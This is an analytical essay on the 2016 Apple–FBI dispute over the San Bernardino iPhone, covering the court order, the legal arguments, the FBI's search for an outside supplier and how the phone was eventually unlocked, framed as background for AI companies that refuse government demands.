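# The FBI's third-party unlock of the San Bernardino iPhone, and what it shows about AI companies that refuse governments

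## The locked phone, the court order and Apple's refusal

The Apple–FBI dispute of 2016 was a court case about whether the US government could make Apple help it defeat the security of an iPhone. One of the two attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015 had used the phone, and the FBI could not unlock it. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode. Apple refused, and the two sides exchanged written arguments for a month, but Pym never ruled on them. On 28 March, the government told the court that it had accessed the data without Apple's help (Choi, 2017), after an outside firm unlocked the phone.

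AI companies have since refused governments too, most prominently in 2026, when the Pentagon replaced Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The iPhone case's value as a guide to that one depends on why the FBI thought it needed Apple. The reasons were partly technical and partly legal.

### The phone, and what the FBI already had

Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people and wounded 22 at the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino, California, on 2 December 2015. A post that morning on a Facebook page linked to Malik pledged allegiance to the leader of Islamic State. Both attackers died in a shoot-out with police later that day. Investigators found two of Farook's own mobile devices destroyed in a dumpster behind his home. Agents searching a car under a warrant found a third device intact, an iPhone 5c running iOS 9. These facts come from the US Department of Justice's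 *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016), the filing that began the dispute.

The iPhone belonged to Farook's employer, the San Bernardino County Department of Public Health, which agreed to the search. Farook had also signed a policy that let the department search any device it gave him. The government therefore had a warrant and the owner's consent, and its right to the data was not in dispute with Apple.

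The FBI also already had much of the phone's contents from several iCloud backups, which Apple keeps on its servers. They showed that Farook had been in touch with people who later died in the attack. But the backups, almost weekly until then, stopped on 19 October 2015, about six weeks before the shooting. Christopher Pluhar, the FBI agent who ran the regional forensics laboratory, took this as a sign that Farook had switched them off. Phone company records showed contact with Malik through the phone between July and November, but Pluhar found none of it in the backups.

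The government, then, mainly wanted six weeks of data that might exist nowhere else. But in a brief of 15 March, Apple (2016) quoted San Bernardino's own police chief, who saw "a reasonably good chance" that the phone held nothing of value.

### How the lock worked

An iPhone 5c encrypts its files, and decrypting them requires both the user's passcode and a 256-bit key, called the UID, which Apple fuses into each phone during manufacture. When somebody enters a passcode, the phone combines it with the UID, and only the right passcode decrypts the files. Investigators therefore have to guess passcodes on the phone itself, because a faster computer with a copy of the encrypted files would lack the UID.

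Apple said in its iOS security guide that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes 800 seconds, so a four-digit code is weak and a longer one is much stronger.

| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | about 13 minutes |
| Six digits | 1,000,000 | about 22 hours |
| Six lower-case letters and digits | about 2.2 billion | about five and a half years |

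On average, finding the right code would take half as long as trying every code. Farook's passcode was numeric and, by most accounts, four digits long, so encryption alone would have delayed the FBI by about a quarter of an hour.

The obstacle was a set of iOS rules that limited passcode guessing, which the US Department of Justice called "non-encryption" barriers. A person had to type each code on the screen by hand. The phone also imposed waits after repeated mistakes: one minute after the fifth wrong guess, five minutes after the sixth, fifteen after each of the seventh and eighth, and an hour after the ninth. The waits before a tenth guess total 96 minutes. If the one-hour wait then applied to every further guess, trying all 10,000 codes would take well over a year.

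iOS had an optional erase function that destroyed the encryption keys after ten wrong guesses in a row, leaving the phone's files permanently unreadable. Ten guesses at a random four-digit code have a one in a thousand chance of success. Nobody could tell from the outside whether the function was on for Farook's phone. Pluhar suspected that it was, because a county employee told him the department had issued the phone with it on and because the latest backup showed it on.

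An engineer with the right skills might have written a version of iOS without these rules, but the phone would not have run it without Apple's cryptographic signature. The processor of an iPhone 5c checks for this signature at start-up, and only the holder of Apple's secret signing key can make it. This was the government's main reason for claiming that it needed Apple.

### What Pym ordered

Prosecutors applied for the order *ex parte*, without Apple's involvement at that stage, and Pym signed it the same day. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required Apple to disable or bypass the erase function, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically (by cable, Bluetooth or Wi-Fi) and remove every delay between guesses except what the hardware imposed. Apple did not have to decrypt anything or find the passcode.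 With these changes, the FBI could guess the passcode itself, in minutes if it had four digits.

Pym's order also described how Apple might do it. Apple could supply a signed software file that would load into the phone's temporary memory and leave the stored operating system and data alone. Apple was to write the phone's identifier into the file so that it would run only on that phone. The work could take place at Apple's site, with the FBI connecting remotely. Apple could propose another method, subject to the government's agreement. It was to tell the government what the work would reasonably cost, and it had five business days to object that the order was unreasonably burdensome. Apple's lawyers called the proposed software "GovtOS".

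### The All Writs Act

No statute dealt specifically with orders of this kind, so the government relied on the All Writs Act. This 1789 law lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", as long as the writs fit the usages and principles of law. A court can therefore issue the further orders it needs to carry out a lawful decision, which in this case was the search warrant.

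The Supreme Court considered how far such orders can reach third parties in *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI suspected a gambling operation in Manhattan and wanted to use a pen register, a device that records dialled numbers. Agents could find no place to attach one without tipping off the suspects, so a judge ordered the telephone company to help. The Supreme Court upheld the order and weighed three factors. The company was close to the matter, because the suspects were using its lines. The burden was slight, because the company used pen registers in its own business and would be paid. And its help was necessary, because the Court saw "no conceivable way" for the FBI to do the job without it. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, saying he could not believe that the first Congress had meant to give judges a "roving commission". Apple's lawyers used the phrase in February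 2016. According to *Apple's legal arguments in iPhone encryption case* (2016), a news summary of their motion, they denied that the Act allowed a roving commission "to conscript and commandeer Apple".

### Apple's objections and the government's answers

Apple argued that it was too far removed from the case because it did not own the phone, had no existing means of reading the data, and had no link to the crime, which was over, whereas the gamblers in the 1977 case were still using the telephone company's lines. The US Department of Justice replied in *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel and Opposition* (2016) that Apple keeps a connection to every iPhone it sells. It licenses the software instead of selling it, signs every update, and had been in contact with this phone as late as October 2015, when the phone was last backed up. Above all, the department argued, Apple had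 designed the barrier that now blocked the warrant.

The government also attributed the refusal to marketing, a charge it had first made in a motion of 19 February that eWeek reported. Apple replied that it had run 627 advertisements in the United States since October 2014 and that none had promoted blocking police requests. But Apple had once told customers in its published privacy statement that "Unlike our competitors, Apple cannot bypass your passcode", which gave the government a fair retort. Apple's motive makes little difference to the legal question, however, and James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress that he did not doubt that motive.

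Apple first argued that the order was burdensome because of the labour it required. It estimated that six to ten engineers and other employees would need two to four weeks, in a passage of its motion that the blog emptywheel quoted in *Working Thread Apple Response* (2016). The US Department of Justice replied that Apple had more than 100,000 employees and annual revenue of over $200 billion, and it offered to pay. It also cited *Mountain Bell* (1980), in which the federal appeals court whose rulings bind California upheld an order that made a telephone company program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple countered that the "programming" there consisted of a technician working a teletypewriter to switch on tracing that the company already used, and that nobody had designed a new product. That distinction is sound, but Apple's complaint about effort was weak, and most of its brief was about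 what would happen once the software existed.

The two sides disagreed about engineering as well as law. The government maintained that the software could never threaten another phone because it would carry the identifier of Farook's phone. Changing the identifier would invalidate Apple's signature, and no iPhone with its security intact would then run the software. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, answered in a sworn declaration that Apple writes one operating system for each model and adds the identifier during installation. Once GovtOS existed, he said, Apple or "a malicious actor with sufficient access" could adapt it to another phone of the same model in minutes.

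Both accounts can be true. A thief who stole the finished file could do little with it without Apple's signing key. But the signature would not protect against a second court order telling Apple to sign another copy, and further orders were almost certain. Comey told a House committee that he would "of course" go back to court in later cases, and Apple cited testimony from Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, about thousands of phones. In its motion, quoted in the ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software*, Apple predicted that another prosecutor would ask for the same thing within "a matter of days". Apple added that a tool in regular use is harder to keep secret than one used once and destroyed.

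The US Department of Justice replied that courts decide the case in front of them. It pointed out that in 1977 the Supreme Court had weighed only the burden of the order before it, though the court knew the telephone company would face more. On the risk of theft, the department argued that Apple already guarded its source code and signing key, which would be far more dangerous to lose. In a footnote, it suggested that Apple could hand them over instead if it preferred to spare its programmers the work. Apple read this as a threat and called the security implications catastrophic.

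Apple next objected that Congress had considered such powers and withheld them. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that the authorities can tap them. Apple pointed out that the act bars law enforcement agencies from dictating the design of a communication service and exempts providers of "information services". Even a carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it provided the encryption and has the means to undo it. When senators asked about encryption in 1994, Louis Freeh, then the FBI director, said that encrypted traffic would be his problem. The FBI had since lobbied for wider powers, but the Obama administration had recently dropped a plan to ask Congress for them.

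The government replied that CALEA covers live interception on networks, not data stored on a phone. It also argued that the ban on dictating designs limits only what CALEA itself authorises, not a court's older powers. Finally, it said that little can be learned from a bill Congress never passed, since legislators may have thought the All Writs Act was already sufficient. A judge could have ruled either way, and a magistrate judge in Brooklyn had just ruled for Apple in a separate case.

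Apple's constitutional argument was more ambitious. It contended that code is speech, that writing it involves countless expressive choices, and that the First Amendment bars the state from making anyone speak against their convictions. Signing the code would make matters worse, Apple argued, because the company would be endorsing something it thought dangerous. The US Department of Justice answered that the order compelled conduct, namely removing a barrier, and affected speech only incidentally. It said that Apple could write the code however it liked so long as it worked, that nobody outside the company would read it, and that the legal system compels unwilling speech every day when it calls witnesses. American courts had treated code as speech in some settings, but the cases Apple relied on involved people whom the law had stopped from publishing software, not a company forced to write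 it in private.

The last of the 1977 factors, the necessity test, is whether the government needed this particular company's help. In February, the US Department of Justice told Pym that the assistance "can only be provided by Apple". Pluhar swore that he had looked for other methods with Apple's staff and the FBI's technical experts and had found none feasible.

Among other objections, Apple faulted the FBI for having the county change the password of Farook's iCloud account soon after the attack, which Apple said had removed the chance of a fresh backup from the phone. Comey conceded to Congress that this was a mistake, but the US Department of Justice insisted that no such backup would have worked. Agents had found the phone switched off, and an iPhone that has been off will not back up until someone enters the passcode. Some data, such as the record of recent keystrokes, never goes to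 iCloud. The government seems to have had the stronger technical argument.

The government's case was weaker on whether anyone else could open the phone. Apple quoted Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, who said every expert he knew believed the National Security Agency could do it. Susan Landau, a professor who testified to Congress on encryption, said forensic specialists already had solutions. Apple's engineer noted that the government's own technical witness had described outside firms coming close to a tool that would defeat part of the iPhone's protection. The government did not deny that other agencies might help, but argued that it had no duty to ask all of them, because the Act covers writs that are "necessary or appropriate" and the FBI had not asked the whole federal government for help in 1977 either. It added that no one disputed the evidence that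 the FBI could not unlock the phone without Apple.

Apple's lawyers argued that if the courts' power over a company grows as the FBI's own abilities shrink, the FBI has little reason to improve those abilities. It also follows that anything the government can obtain elsewhere weakens its claim on the company that refused.

### Two ways round a refusal

A government that cannot compel a company to help, or would rather not wait for a court, can try to do without it. One way is to break into the company's product. This requires someone to find an exploit, which is a technique or program that uses a flaw in a product to make it do what its maker tried to prevent. Breaking in was the FBI's only alternative to Apple's help in 2016, because the data it wanted was on one particular phone. A phone from another maker would have been useless. The company keeps some power in this situation, since it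 can look for the flaw and repair it in later versions.

In the replacement route, the government uses another supplier's product instead of the refusing company's. This works when the government wants a capability, such as translation or document analysis, and does not care whose product provides it. The Pentagon took this route when it replaced Claude in 2026. The route does not depend on a flaw in the refusing company's product, so that company has nothing to repair. It does require an outside supplier, meaning any firm other than the refusing one, whose product is good enough for the job.

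## How an outside firm opened the phone

On 21 March 2016, prosecutors asked Pym to postpone the next day's hearing with Apple. The U.S. government (2016) wrote that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into Farook's phone on 20 March, and that the FBI still had to test whether the method would damage the data. Prosecutors reported success a week later in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Status Report*.

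Neither filing named the outside supplier. The best public account of how the FBI found it is *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The office, the department's internal watchdog, investigated because a senior FBI official feared that colleagues had kept quiet about a way into the phone.

| Date | Event |
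|---|---|
| 3 December 2015 | FBI agents seize the phone |
| 9 February 2016 | Comey tells a Senate committee that the FBI cannot get at the data |
| 11 February | An FBI manager asks colleagues for any solution; another manager, by his own account, then starts contacting suppliers |
| 16 February | Pym orders Apple to help |
| 1 March | Comey tells a House committee that the FBI needs Apple |
| 16 March | A supplier comes forward with a possible solution |
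| 20 March | The supplier demonstrates it to FBI leaders |
| 21 March | Prosecutors tell the court and ask for a delay |
| 28 March | Prosecutors report success and drop the case |

On this timeline, the FBI had the phone for ten weeks before asking the supplier for help, and the supplier then needed just under five weeks.

### Why the FBI asked late

The Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, part of the FBI's Operational Technology Division, was responsible for opening the phone. It recovers evidence from digital devices, mostly for criminal cases. The division's Remote Operations Unit breaks into computers and phones with classified tools and works closely with companies that develop such tools. The two units belonged to separate sections, and neither chief could remember the remote operations unit giving the cryptographic unit a technique for a criminal case.

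The cryptographic unit left its search to one senior engineer, who asked around in the FBI and at other agencies. Nobody kept a record of these conversations. His chief asked whether he had checked with "everybody", and he said he had. The chief later could not tell the Inspector General whether the engineer had asked anyone in the remote operations unit, but said he would be "stunned" if the engineer had not.

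By the chief's own account, his unit asked other teams only what they already had and never asked them to check with their suppliers, so the search did not include the companies. The head of the forensics section, one level above him, assumed that all the teams had checked anyway. Stephen Richardson, who ran the whole division, spoke of a "full court press" and told his superiors that his staff had searched properly. He believed this, and they passed it on to Congress and the prosecutors.

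The wording of the request may also have discouraged other teams from helping. The cryptographic unit's chief recalled telling them that anything incriminating on the phone would probably be used in criminal court. Farook and Malik were dead, so any trial would have been of someone else. Prosecutors may have to explain in court how they obtained their evidence, so a team with a classified tool had a reason not to offer it. The head of the forensics section did not think the unit had limited its request in this way. The Inspector General considered the risk that a team would withhold a tool foreseeable, and found it troubling whether or not such a tool existed.

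The chief of the remote operations unit gave a different reason for staying out of it. He described a "line in the sand" between national security and criminal work, and said that since he took over the unit in 2010, people had told him its classified techniques were off limits in criminal cases. The written rule was looser. A January 2002 memorandum by Larry Thompson, then deputy attorney general, allowed such techniques if the deputy attorney general approved. The chief knew of two occasions when the FBI had used this procedure, and took them as proof of how hard it was. The cryptographic unit's chief said there was no such line, only a preference for unclassified methods.

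On 9 February, the remote operations chief heard about Comey's Senate testimony but still did nothing. Two days later, at the division's monthly managers' meeting, the head of the forensics section said his staff were having trouble with the phone and preparing for court. He asked "anyone" with "any kind of solution" to let him know. The remote operations chief said this request changed his mind. He contacted his suppliers on his own initiative and told nobody. He already knew that one of them had done almost 90 percent of the work needed to open an iPhone 5c running iOS 9.

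His own supervisor's changing statements made this account less certain. In his first interview, the supervisor said he had not raised the phone with the remote operations chief at the outset because it was not in his "lane". After reading a draft of the findings, he said he probably had, and produced a handwritten note dated 14 December 2015 that mentioned two iPhones from the shooting. The Inspector General did not think the note settled the question. Even in the supervisor's second version, nobody asked the remote operations unit to approach its suppliers until mid-February.

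If the remote operations chief had made his calls on the day agents seized the phone, and the supplier had needed the same five weeks, the FBI could have had its method in early January, more than a month before prosecutors went to Pym. This estimate is based only on the dates, and the supplier might not have had staff to spare in December, or its work may have been less advanced then.

### Whether anyone hid a solution

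Amy Hess, the executive assistant director in charge of the FBI's science and technology branch, was the official who feared a cover-up. She had sensed during the search that she was not getting a straight answer. When a deputy in the technology division told her that the forensics section had no solution, she replied, "That's not what I asked." She wanted to know whether anyone in the division had one, and told the deputy to ask everyone else. Her questions may have led to the appeal at the 11 February meeting.

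After the demonstration in March, Hess heard that the two unit chiefs had argued over using the supplier's technique. She began to suspect that the cryptographic unit's chief had known of a solution and said nothing because he wanted a court ruling against Apple. That would have meant she and Comey had misled Congress. She described Farook's phone as the "poster child" for what the FBI calls Going Dark, its loss of access to evidence because of encryption and other new technology. The FBI's inspection division passed her concerns to the Inspector General on 31 August 2016.

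Some of what she had heard was true. The cryptographic unit's chief admitted that he became frustrated when the case against Apple could not go on and took it out on the remote operations chief. He asked about the call to the supplier, "Why did you do that for?" The remote operations chief remembered him as "definitely not happy".

But his anger is poor evidence that he had a way into the phone all along. He was criticizing a colleague for finding one, which suggests he had none himself. The Inspector General found no sign that the technology division could open the phone when Comey testified or when prosecutors first went to court, and concluded that the testimony and the court filings were accurate when made.

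Even so, according to the Inspector General, the cryptographic unit's chief may not have been interested in every possible solution, only in unclassified techniques that the FBI or its partner agencies already had and could readily disclose in court. The Register's *Did the FBI engineer its iPhone encryption court showdown with Apple* (2018) went further and suggested that the FBI may have deliberately avoided finding out what its own units could do. The evidence is consistent with that, but equally with carelessness, since a unit that relies on one engineer's contacts and keeps no notes can miss a great deal unintentionally.

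The Inspector General called the filings accurate but found that the assumptions behind them were wrong. Comey's statement that the FBI could not open the phone was true. The prosecutors also claimed that only Apple could help, but nobody had done the work to support that claim, and a manager in the same division knew of a company that had nearly finished a method for unlocking the phone. The Inspector General said that the FBI's leaders and the prosecutors should have heard about the company early enough to consider it before they took Apple to court.

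At the time, the technology division had no written rule on what its staff had to check before someone swore to a court that the FBI could not do something. Its managers later told the cryptographic unit to consult the remote operations unit whenever it could not open a device. The FBI also changed the leadership of the units involved.

### Did the FBI prompt the supplier?

After reading a draft of the findings in 2018, the FBI told the Inspector General that development of the technique had not been delayed. It said that police forces and intelligence agencies around the world wanted a way into such phones, and that the supplier had been working on one for some time as part of a larger project. The FBI added that at a meeting about something else in November 2017, a representative of the supplier had said that the company developed the technique on its own and then approached the FBI. The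 FBI did not say who attended the meeting for either side.

The remote operations chief flatly contradicted this. He managed the FBI's relationship with the supplier, and he said the supplier had already set the unfinished work aside when he called in mid-February. It had several projects under way and moved people between them as priorities changed. He said it moved people back to this project at his request and finished the remaining 10 percent.

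His account has better support. His supervisor agreed that he had asked the supplier for help a month before it came forward. The cryptographic unit's chief in effect agreed too, although he had no reason to do him a favour and had been angry with him for speeding up the solution. That quarrel makes little sense if the supplier came forward unprompted. The FBI's contrary evidence was a secondhand report of one remark, made 20 months after the event by someone it did not name. The FBI also had an interest in its version, because if the supplier had worked at its own pace, the late request had not delayed the unlock. The Inspector General described the conflict and noted the evidence that agreed with the chief's testimony, but did not decide between the two accounts.

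The court filing of 21 March fits the FBI's account better than the remote operations chief's. The U.S. government told Pym that publicity about the case had led people outside the government to keep offering ideas, and then described the demonstration. This gave the impression that a stranger had come forward after reading the news. The prosecutors may well have believed this, because the chief had told nobody that he was making calls.

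### Azimuth and Condor

For five years, most people who followed the case thought the supplier was Cellebrite, an Israeli company known for unlocking phones for the police. The Register still assumed this in March 2018. According to Motherboard's *Hacking Startup 'Azimuth Security' Unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone*, the rumour came from a single unsubstantiated report in the Israeli press.

In April 2021, the Washington Post named a different company, Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm that finds flaws in widely used software and develops hacking tools for governments. According to 9to5Mac's summary of the article, Azimuth's founder, Mark Dowd, had found a flaw in the iPhone before the San Bernardino attack. The flaw was in open-source code from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, that Apple used to let people plug accessories into the phone's charging port. Dowd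 thought he might use it to build a hacking tool some day, but Azimuth was busy with other projects.

After Comey told Congress that the FBI could not open the phone, Dowd saw the news reports and realised he might be able to help. The FBI contacted him in Sydney at about the same time. Dowd gave the job to David Wang, a 30-year-old colleague in Portland, Oregon, who specialised in breaking iPhone security.

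The flaw in the accessory code was only the first step. *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist's iPhone* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the Post's description of the rest. Wang used the flaw Dowd had found to write an exploit that gave him initial access to the phone. He linked it to a second exploit that gave him more freedom to act inside the system, then to a third that gave him full control of the phone's main processor. Another Azimuth researcher had already written the third. Such a chain is necessary because a modern phone keeps its parts separate, so a fault in one (here, the accessory code) does not immediately expose the others.

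Once Wang controlled the processor, he could run his own software without Apple's signature. His program tried passcodes at high speed and kept the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong guesses. This was very close to what Pym had ordered Apple to build. Wang and Dowd tested the exploit chain, which Wang named Condor, on about a dozen iPhone 5c handsets, some of which they had bought on eBay.

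The Post relied on anonymous sources, and no one involved has confirmed the story on the record. Azimuth, its parent company L3Harris and the FBI did not respond when Motherboard asked about Azimuth's role, and Apple declined to comment. But several years earlier, Motherboard's own anonymous source, who knew about Azimuth's operations, had said that the firm had built a "one-off" tool called Condor. Motherboard had also reported in 2018 that Azimuth had sold exploits to the FBI through a partner company, including one for the Tor Browser, which people use to hide their identity online. Given that record, the remote operations unit would naturally have called Azimuth.

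The Post's story also agrees with the Inspector General's findings on several points. In both, the supplier had done part of the work earlier and left it for other projects, and the FBI got in touch in February. But the remote operations chief's figure of "almost 90 percent" finished sounds like more than a flaw and one ready-made exploit, which is roughly what Azimuth had before Wang began. Nobody has explained how the chief arrived at that number. The Post's sources partly support both accounts of who approached whom, since Dowd had thought of offering help and the FBI also contacted him.

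Apple later came close to learning about Condor in court. Wang went on to co-found Corellium, a company that sells virtual iPhones to security researchers, and Apple sued it for copyright infringement in 2019. Apple's lawyers demanded client lists from Azimuth, Corellium's first customer. In April 2020, they asked for every document about any iOS flaw that Corellium or its employees had ever known of. According to 9to5Mac, that request would have revealed Condor, but the court denied it. In December 2020, the judge found that Corellium's product made fair use of Apple's software.

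### A method for under $100

An iPhone 5c could also be opened without Condor. Sergei Skorobogatov, at the University of Cambridge, got round the passcode limit on the same model with about $100 worth of ordinary electronic parts, as he described in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (2016).

His method works because the phone stores its count of wrong passcode guesses in its flash memory (NAND) chip, along with the user's encrypted files. Anyone who copies the chip, makes a few wrong guesses and then restores the copy also restores the old count, so the phone never reaches the long waits or the tenth mistake. The guessing still has to happen on the original phone, because its processor holds the key that no one can copy.

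In March 2016, several experts had suggested that the FBI might use this method. Jonathan Zdziarski, an iPhone forensics specialist, had demonstrated a software version of it on a phone whose restrictions he had first removed. Comey told reporters on 24 March that the method "doesn't work" and that the FBI would not use it.

To show that it does, Skorobogatov had to remove the phone's memory chip, which Apple had soldered and glued to the circuit board with a gap of 0.05 millimetres underneath. He loosened it with air at 330°C and prised it off with a thin blade. Then he wired it to a connector so that he could take it out and put it back. The phone crashed repeatedly because the longer wires distorted the signals. Apple does not publish the commands that pass between the chip and the processor, so he also had to work them out by recording them.

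After that, the procedure was simple. He copied the chip's 8 gigabytes in about 80 minutes, entered six wrong passcodes, switched the phone off, restored the chip and entered six more. Each round took about 90 seconds, and at that rate he calculated that all 10,000 four-digit codes would take some 40 hours. He later managed to make working clones of the chip. With several clones ready in advance, a round took 45 seconds:

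(10,000 ÷ 6) × 45 seconds = 75,000 seconds

Trying every four-digit code would take a little under 21 hours, and a six-digit code would take up to three months. Repeatedly restoring the original chip would probably destroy it long before then, because a six-digit search requires more than 160,000 rewrites and such chips survive only a few thousand.

Comey was therefore wrong about the method. It is less certain that the FBI could have used it on Farook's phone in February. The memory in Skorobogatov's test phone became corrupted twice while he was solving the wiring problems. He recovered by reinstalling Apple's software, and the first time he restored the phone to its factory settings. That would not have helped investigators who wanted the old data. He also warned that removing the chip can damage both the chip and the board. The FBI had only one phone with Farook's data, though it could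 have practised on others. Skorobogatov had a small budget and limited time, and a properly funded team might have made the work much safer.

Citing a June 2016 press report, Skorobogatov also says that the FBI had asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to break into the phone before turning to Apple, and that the NSA could not. Richard Clarke, whom Apple had quoted to Pym on the NSA's abilities, was apparently mistaken. A small company found a solution, and one academic did so six months later.

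### What the FBI paid for, and for how long it worked

The FBI treats the price as classified, but several people have hinted at it. On 21 April 2016, Comey told an audience in London that the FBI had paid more than he would earn in the seven years and four months left in his job, and that it was "worth it" (Associated Press, *FBI head suggests agency paid more than $1M to access iPhone*, 2016). At his salary, that meant more than $1.3 million.

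A week later, several government sources told reporters that the true figure was under $1 million (Reuters, *The FBI Paid Less Than People Thought*, 2016). In May 2017, Senator Dianne Feinstein, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the FBI, said while questioning Comey at a hearing that the bureau had spent $900,000. Her spokesman would not say whether she was estimating or repeating something from an FBI briefing (Tucker, *Sen. Feinstein cites fee she says FBI paid for hacking tool*, 2017). The Post's sources gave the same figure in 2021, when it was already public.

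The FBI most likely paid about $900,000. Feinstein was in a position to know, and the Reuters sources had already contradicted Comey, whose remark sounds like an offhand comparison. Newspapers kept printing "more than $1 million" for years.

The FBI paid for a tool that opened one model of phone. Comey said at Kenyon College in Ohio on 6 April 2016 that it worked only on "a narrow slice of phones", not on the iPhone 5s or 6s (Reisinger, 2016, *Here's What the FBI's iPhone Hack Can Do*). The government sources told Reuters that the FBI could use it on other iPhone 5c handsets running iOS 9 without paying again. They also said that the FBI physically held the tool but did not know in detail how it worked.

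One of those sources added that the FBI guarded the supplier's identity so closely that even Comey did not know it. That is hard to reconcile with Comey's comment at Kenyon College that he knew "a fair amount about" the people who had sold the tool. He may have known what kind of firm it was without knowing its name.

The tool stopped working as soon as Apple updated the phones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed*, a news report on the Inspector General's findings. iTnews' *Australian cyber security consultancy reportedly helped unlock San Bernardino iPhone* relayed the Post's account that the method became useless within months. The tool would presumably still have worked on a 5c that was already in an evidence room and never received the update, but the FBI could not count on it for phones it had yet to seize.

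### What the phone held

The FBI had wanted the phone mainly for data from the six weeks between Farook's last iCloud backup and the attack. It also hoped to explain an 18-minute gap in its record of the day of the attack. Investigators had traced the couple's movements with traffic cameras, surveillance footage and phone masts, but could not say where they had been between 12:59 and 1:17 p.m., about two hours after the shooting began. David Bowdich, an assistant director of the FBI, worried that the couple might have met somebody in that time.

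In April 2016, CBS News' *Source* quoted a law enforcement official as saying that investigators had so far found nothing of real significance on the phone. The Hill's *San Bernardino phone data sheds light on attack timeline* summarised a CNN story in which other officials were more positive. They said that Farook had not used the phone to contact anyone during the 18 minutes, and that it held no sign of contact with supporters of Islamic State. These findings made them more confident that friends and family had not helped the couple.

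By the first anniversary of the attack, FBI spokeswoman Laura Eimiller had told the Los Angeles Times that the phone revealed only data from Farook's work as a health inspector (*A year after the San Bernardino terror attack*, 2016). Unnamed sources said most of it was inspectors' schedules.

The officials who spoke to CNN were right to give the absence of calls some weight, but it is weak evidence because this was Farook's work phone. He had broken another phone so badly that investigators could recover nothing from it, and FBI divers had searched a lake for his home computer's missing hard drive without finding it. If he had arranged to meet someone, he had little reason to use the one device he left intact, which belonged to the county. A year after the attack, and eight months after opening the phone, the FBI still could not say where the couple had been during those 18 minutes.

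## What the unlock did to the court case

The phone held little that investigators could use, but opening it ended the government's case against Apple in eight days. Prosecutors had told Judge Pym in February that only Apple could help, and their claim depended on that under the necessity test. They could no longer say so once an outside supplier had a working exploit.

### From doubt to dismissal

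When the prosecutors first told the court about the new method, they conceded that, if it worked, it "should eliminate the need" for Apple's assistance (Decker, Donahue and Wilkison, 2016, *Government's Ex Parte Application for a Continuance*). Pym held a conference call with both sides at four o'clock that afternoon, 21 hours before the hearing was due to start.

According to the *Reporter's Transcript of Oral Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2016), prosecutor Tracy Wilkison said she had heard of the method only that morning. She said many people had proposed others during the case, and those had failed "one by one". Theodore Boutrous, speaking for Apple, did not oppose a delay, but he asked Pym to cancel her February order at once. He argued that Pym had issued it because the government said it had no alternative, and that the news "nullifies the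 necessity argument". Wilkison called this premature because the method might still fail.

Boutrous also complained that prosecutors had used the order to suggest that Apple was defying a court. Pym said it was not, because nobody could enforce the order until she had made a final decision. She suspended the order without canceling it, citing "uncertainty surrounding the government's need" for Apple's help (*Order Granting Government's Ex Parte Application to Vacate Hearing*, 2016). She told the lawyers that if the method failed, she would be inclined to go ahead with the case, perhaps after more written argument.

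The FBI got the phone's data a week later. Pym's order existed only to help carry out the search warrant, so Apple had no search left to assist, and the U.S. Department of Justice asked Pym to withdraw the order. She did so on 29 March in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (Pym, 2016). She also denied as moot the government's motion to enforce the order and Apple's motion to strike it down, because the parties no longer had a live dispute for her to settle. Her ruling fills less than a page and does not discuss the All Writs Act.

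While the FBI was still testing the third-party method, Apple could use it to dispute the government's claim that it needed Apple's help. Once the method worked, Apple was free of the order but lost its chance of a judgment in its favour.

### Whether Apple lost

The government dropped the case after the FBI got into the phone, so Apple never had to write software that would defeat its own security. The unlock did not defeat Apple, because Apple had objected to writing that software, not to the FBI having Farook's data. It had already handed over the iCloud backups under a warrant. In a statement that Courthouse News reported, Apple said that building such a backdoor would have "set a dangerous precedent", that neither the backdoor nor the precedent came about because the government had dropped the case, and that the case "should never have been brought".

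Apple lost control over who could open an iPhone 5c. A small company had found a way past the passcode limits, and Apple did not know how it worked. This was embarrassing for Apple, which had told customers that it could not bypass their passcodes itself.

Losing in court could have harmed Apple much more than the unlock did. Azimuth's exploit, Condor, worked on only one iPhone model, and only until an update fixed the flaw. A ruling for the government would have encouraged prosecutors to seek orders requiring Apple to sign new software for phone after phone, and Apple could not have ended that obligation with a routine update.

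The government gained the data and avoided a ruling against it, so it could make the same legal argument again. But it lost a test case with unusually favourable facts: a mass shooting, a dead suspect, a valid warrant and a phone owner who consented to the search. According to the Washington Post's 2021 account, FBI officials were relieved to have a way in but somewhat disappointed to lose the chance for a judge to settle whether the government could compel a company to break its own security.

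Officials publicly denied that they had wanted a precedent. Eileen Decker, the US attorney in charge of the case, said in a statement carried by DW that the decision to end it was "based solely" on the FBI's new ability to unlock the phone. The Justice Department kept its wider aim. ABC News' *Justice Department Withdraws Request in Apple iPhone Encryption Case* (2016) quotes its spokeswoman, Melanie Newman, as saying that obtaining digital evidence "remains a priority".

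Just Security's *A Damning Exoneration*, a commentary on the Inspector General's findings, argues that the department chose this case for its publicity. It cites, among other evidence, the department's decision to file the application openly, when prosecutors routinely file such requests under seal. This is weak evidence, because prosecutors in Brooklyn also said they had never meant to seal their application, in a case about an ordinary drug dealer. Hess's description of the phone as a "poster child" is stronger evidence. The FBI could have wanted both the data and the ruling, and Pym remarked during the call that the lawyers seemed to be writing for "multiple audiences".

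A more cynical explanation is that the government feared losing and used the unlock as an excuse to withdraw. It had reason to worry, because a judge in New York had rejected its reading of the All Writs Act three weeks before Pym's hearing was due. But the government kept fighting the New York case after it dropped the California one.

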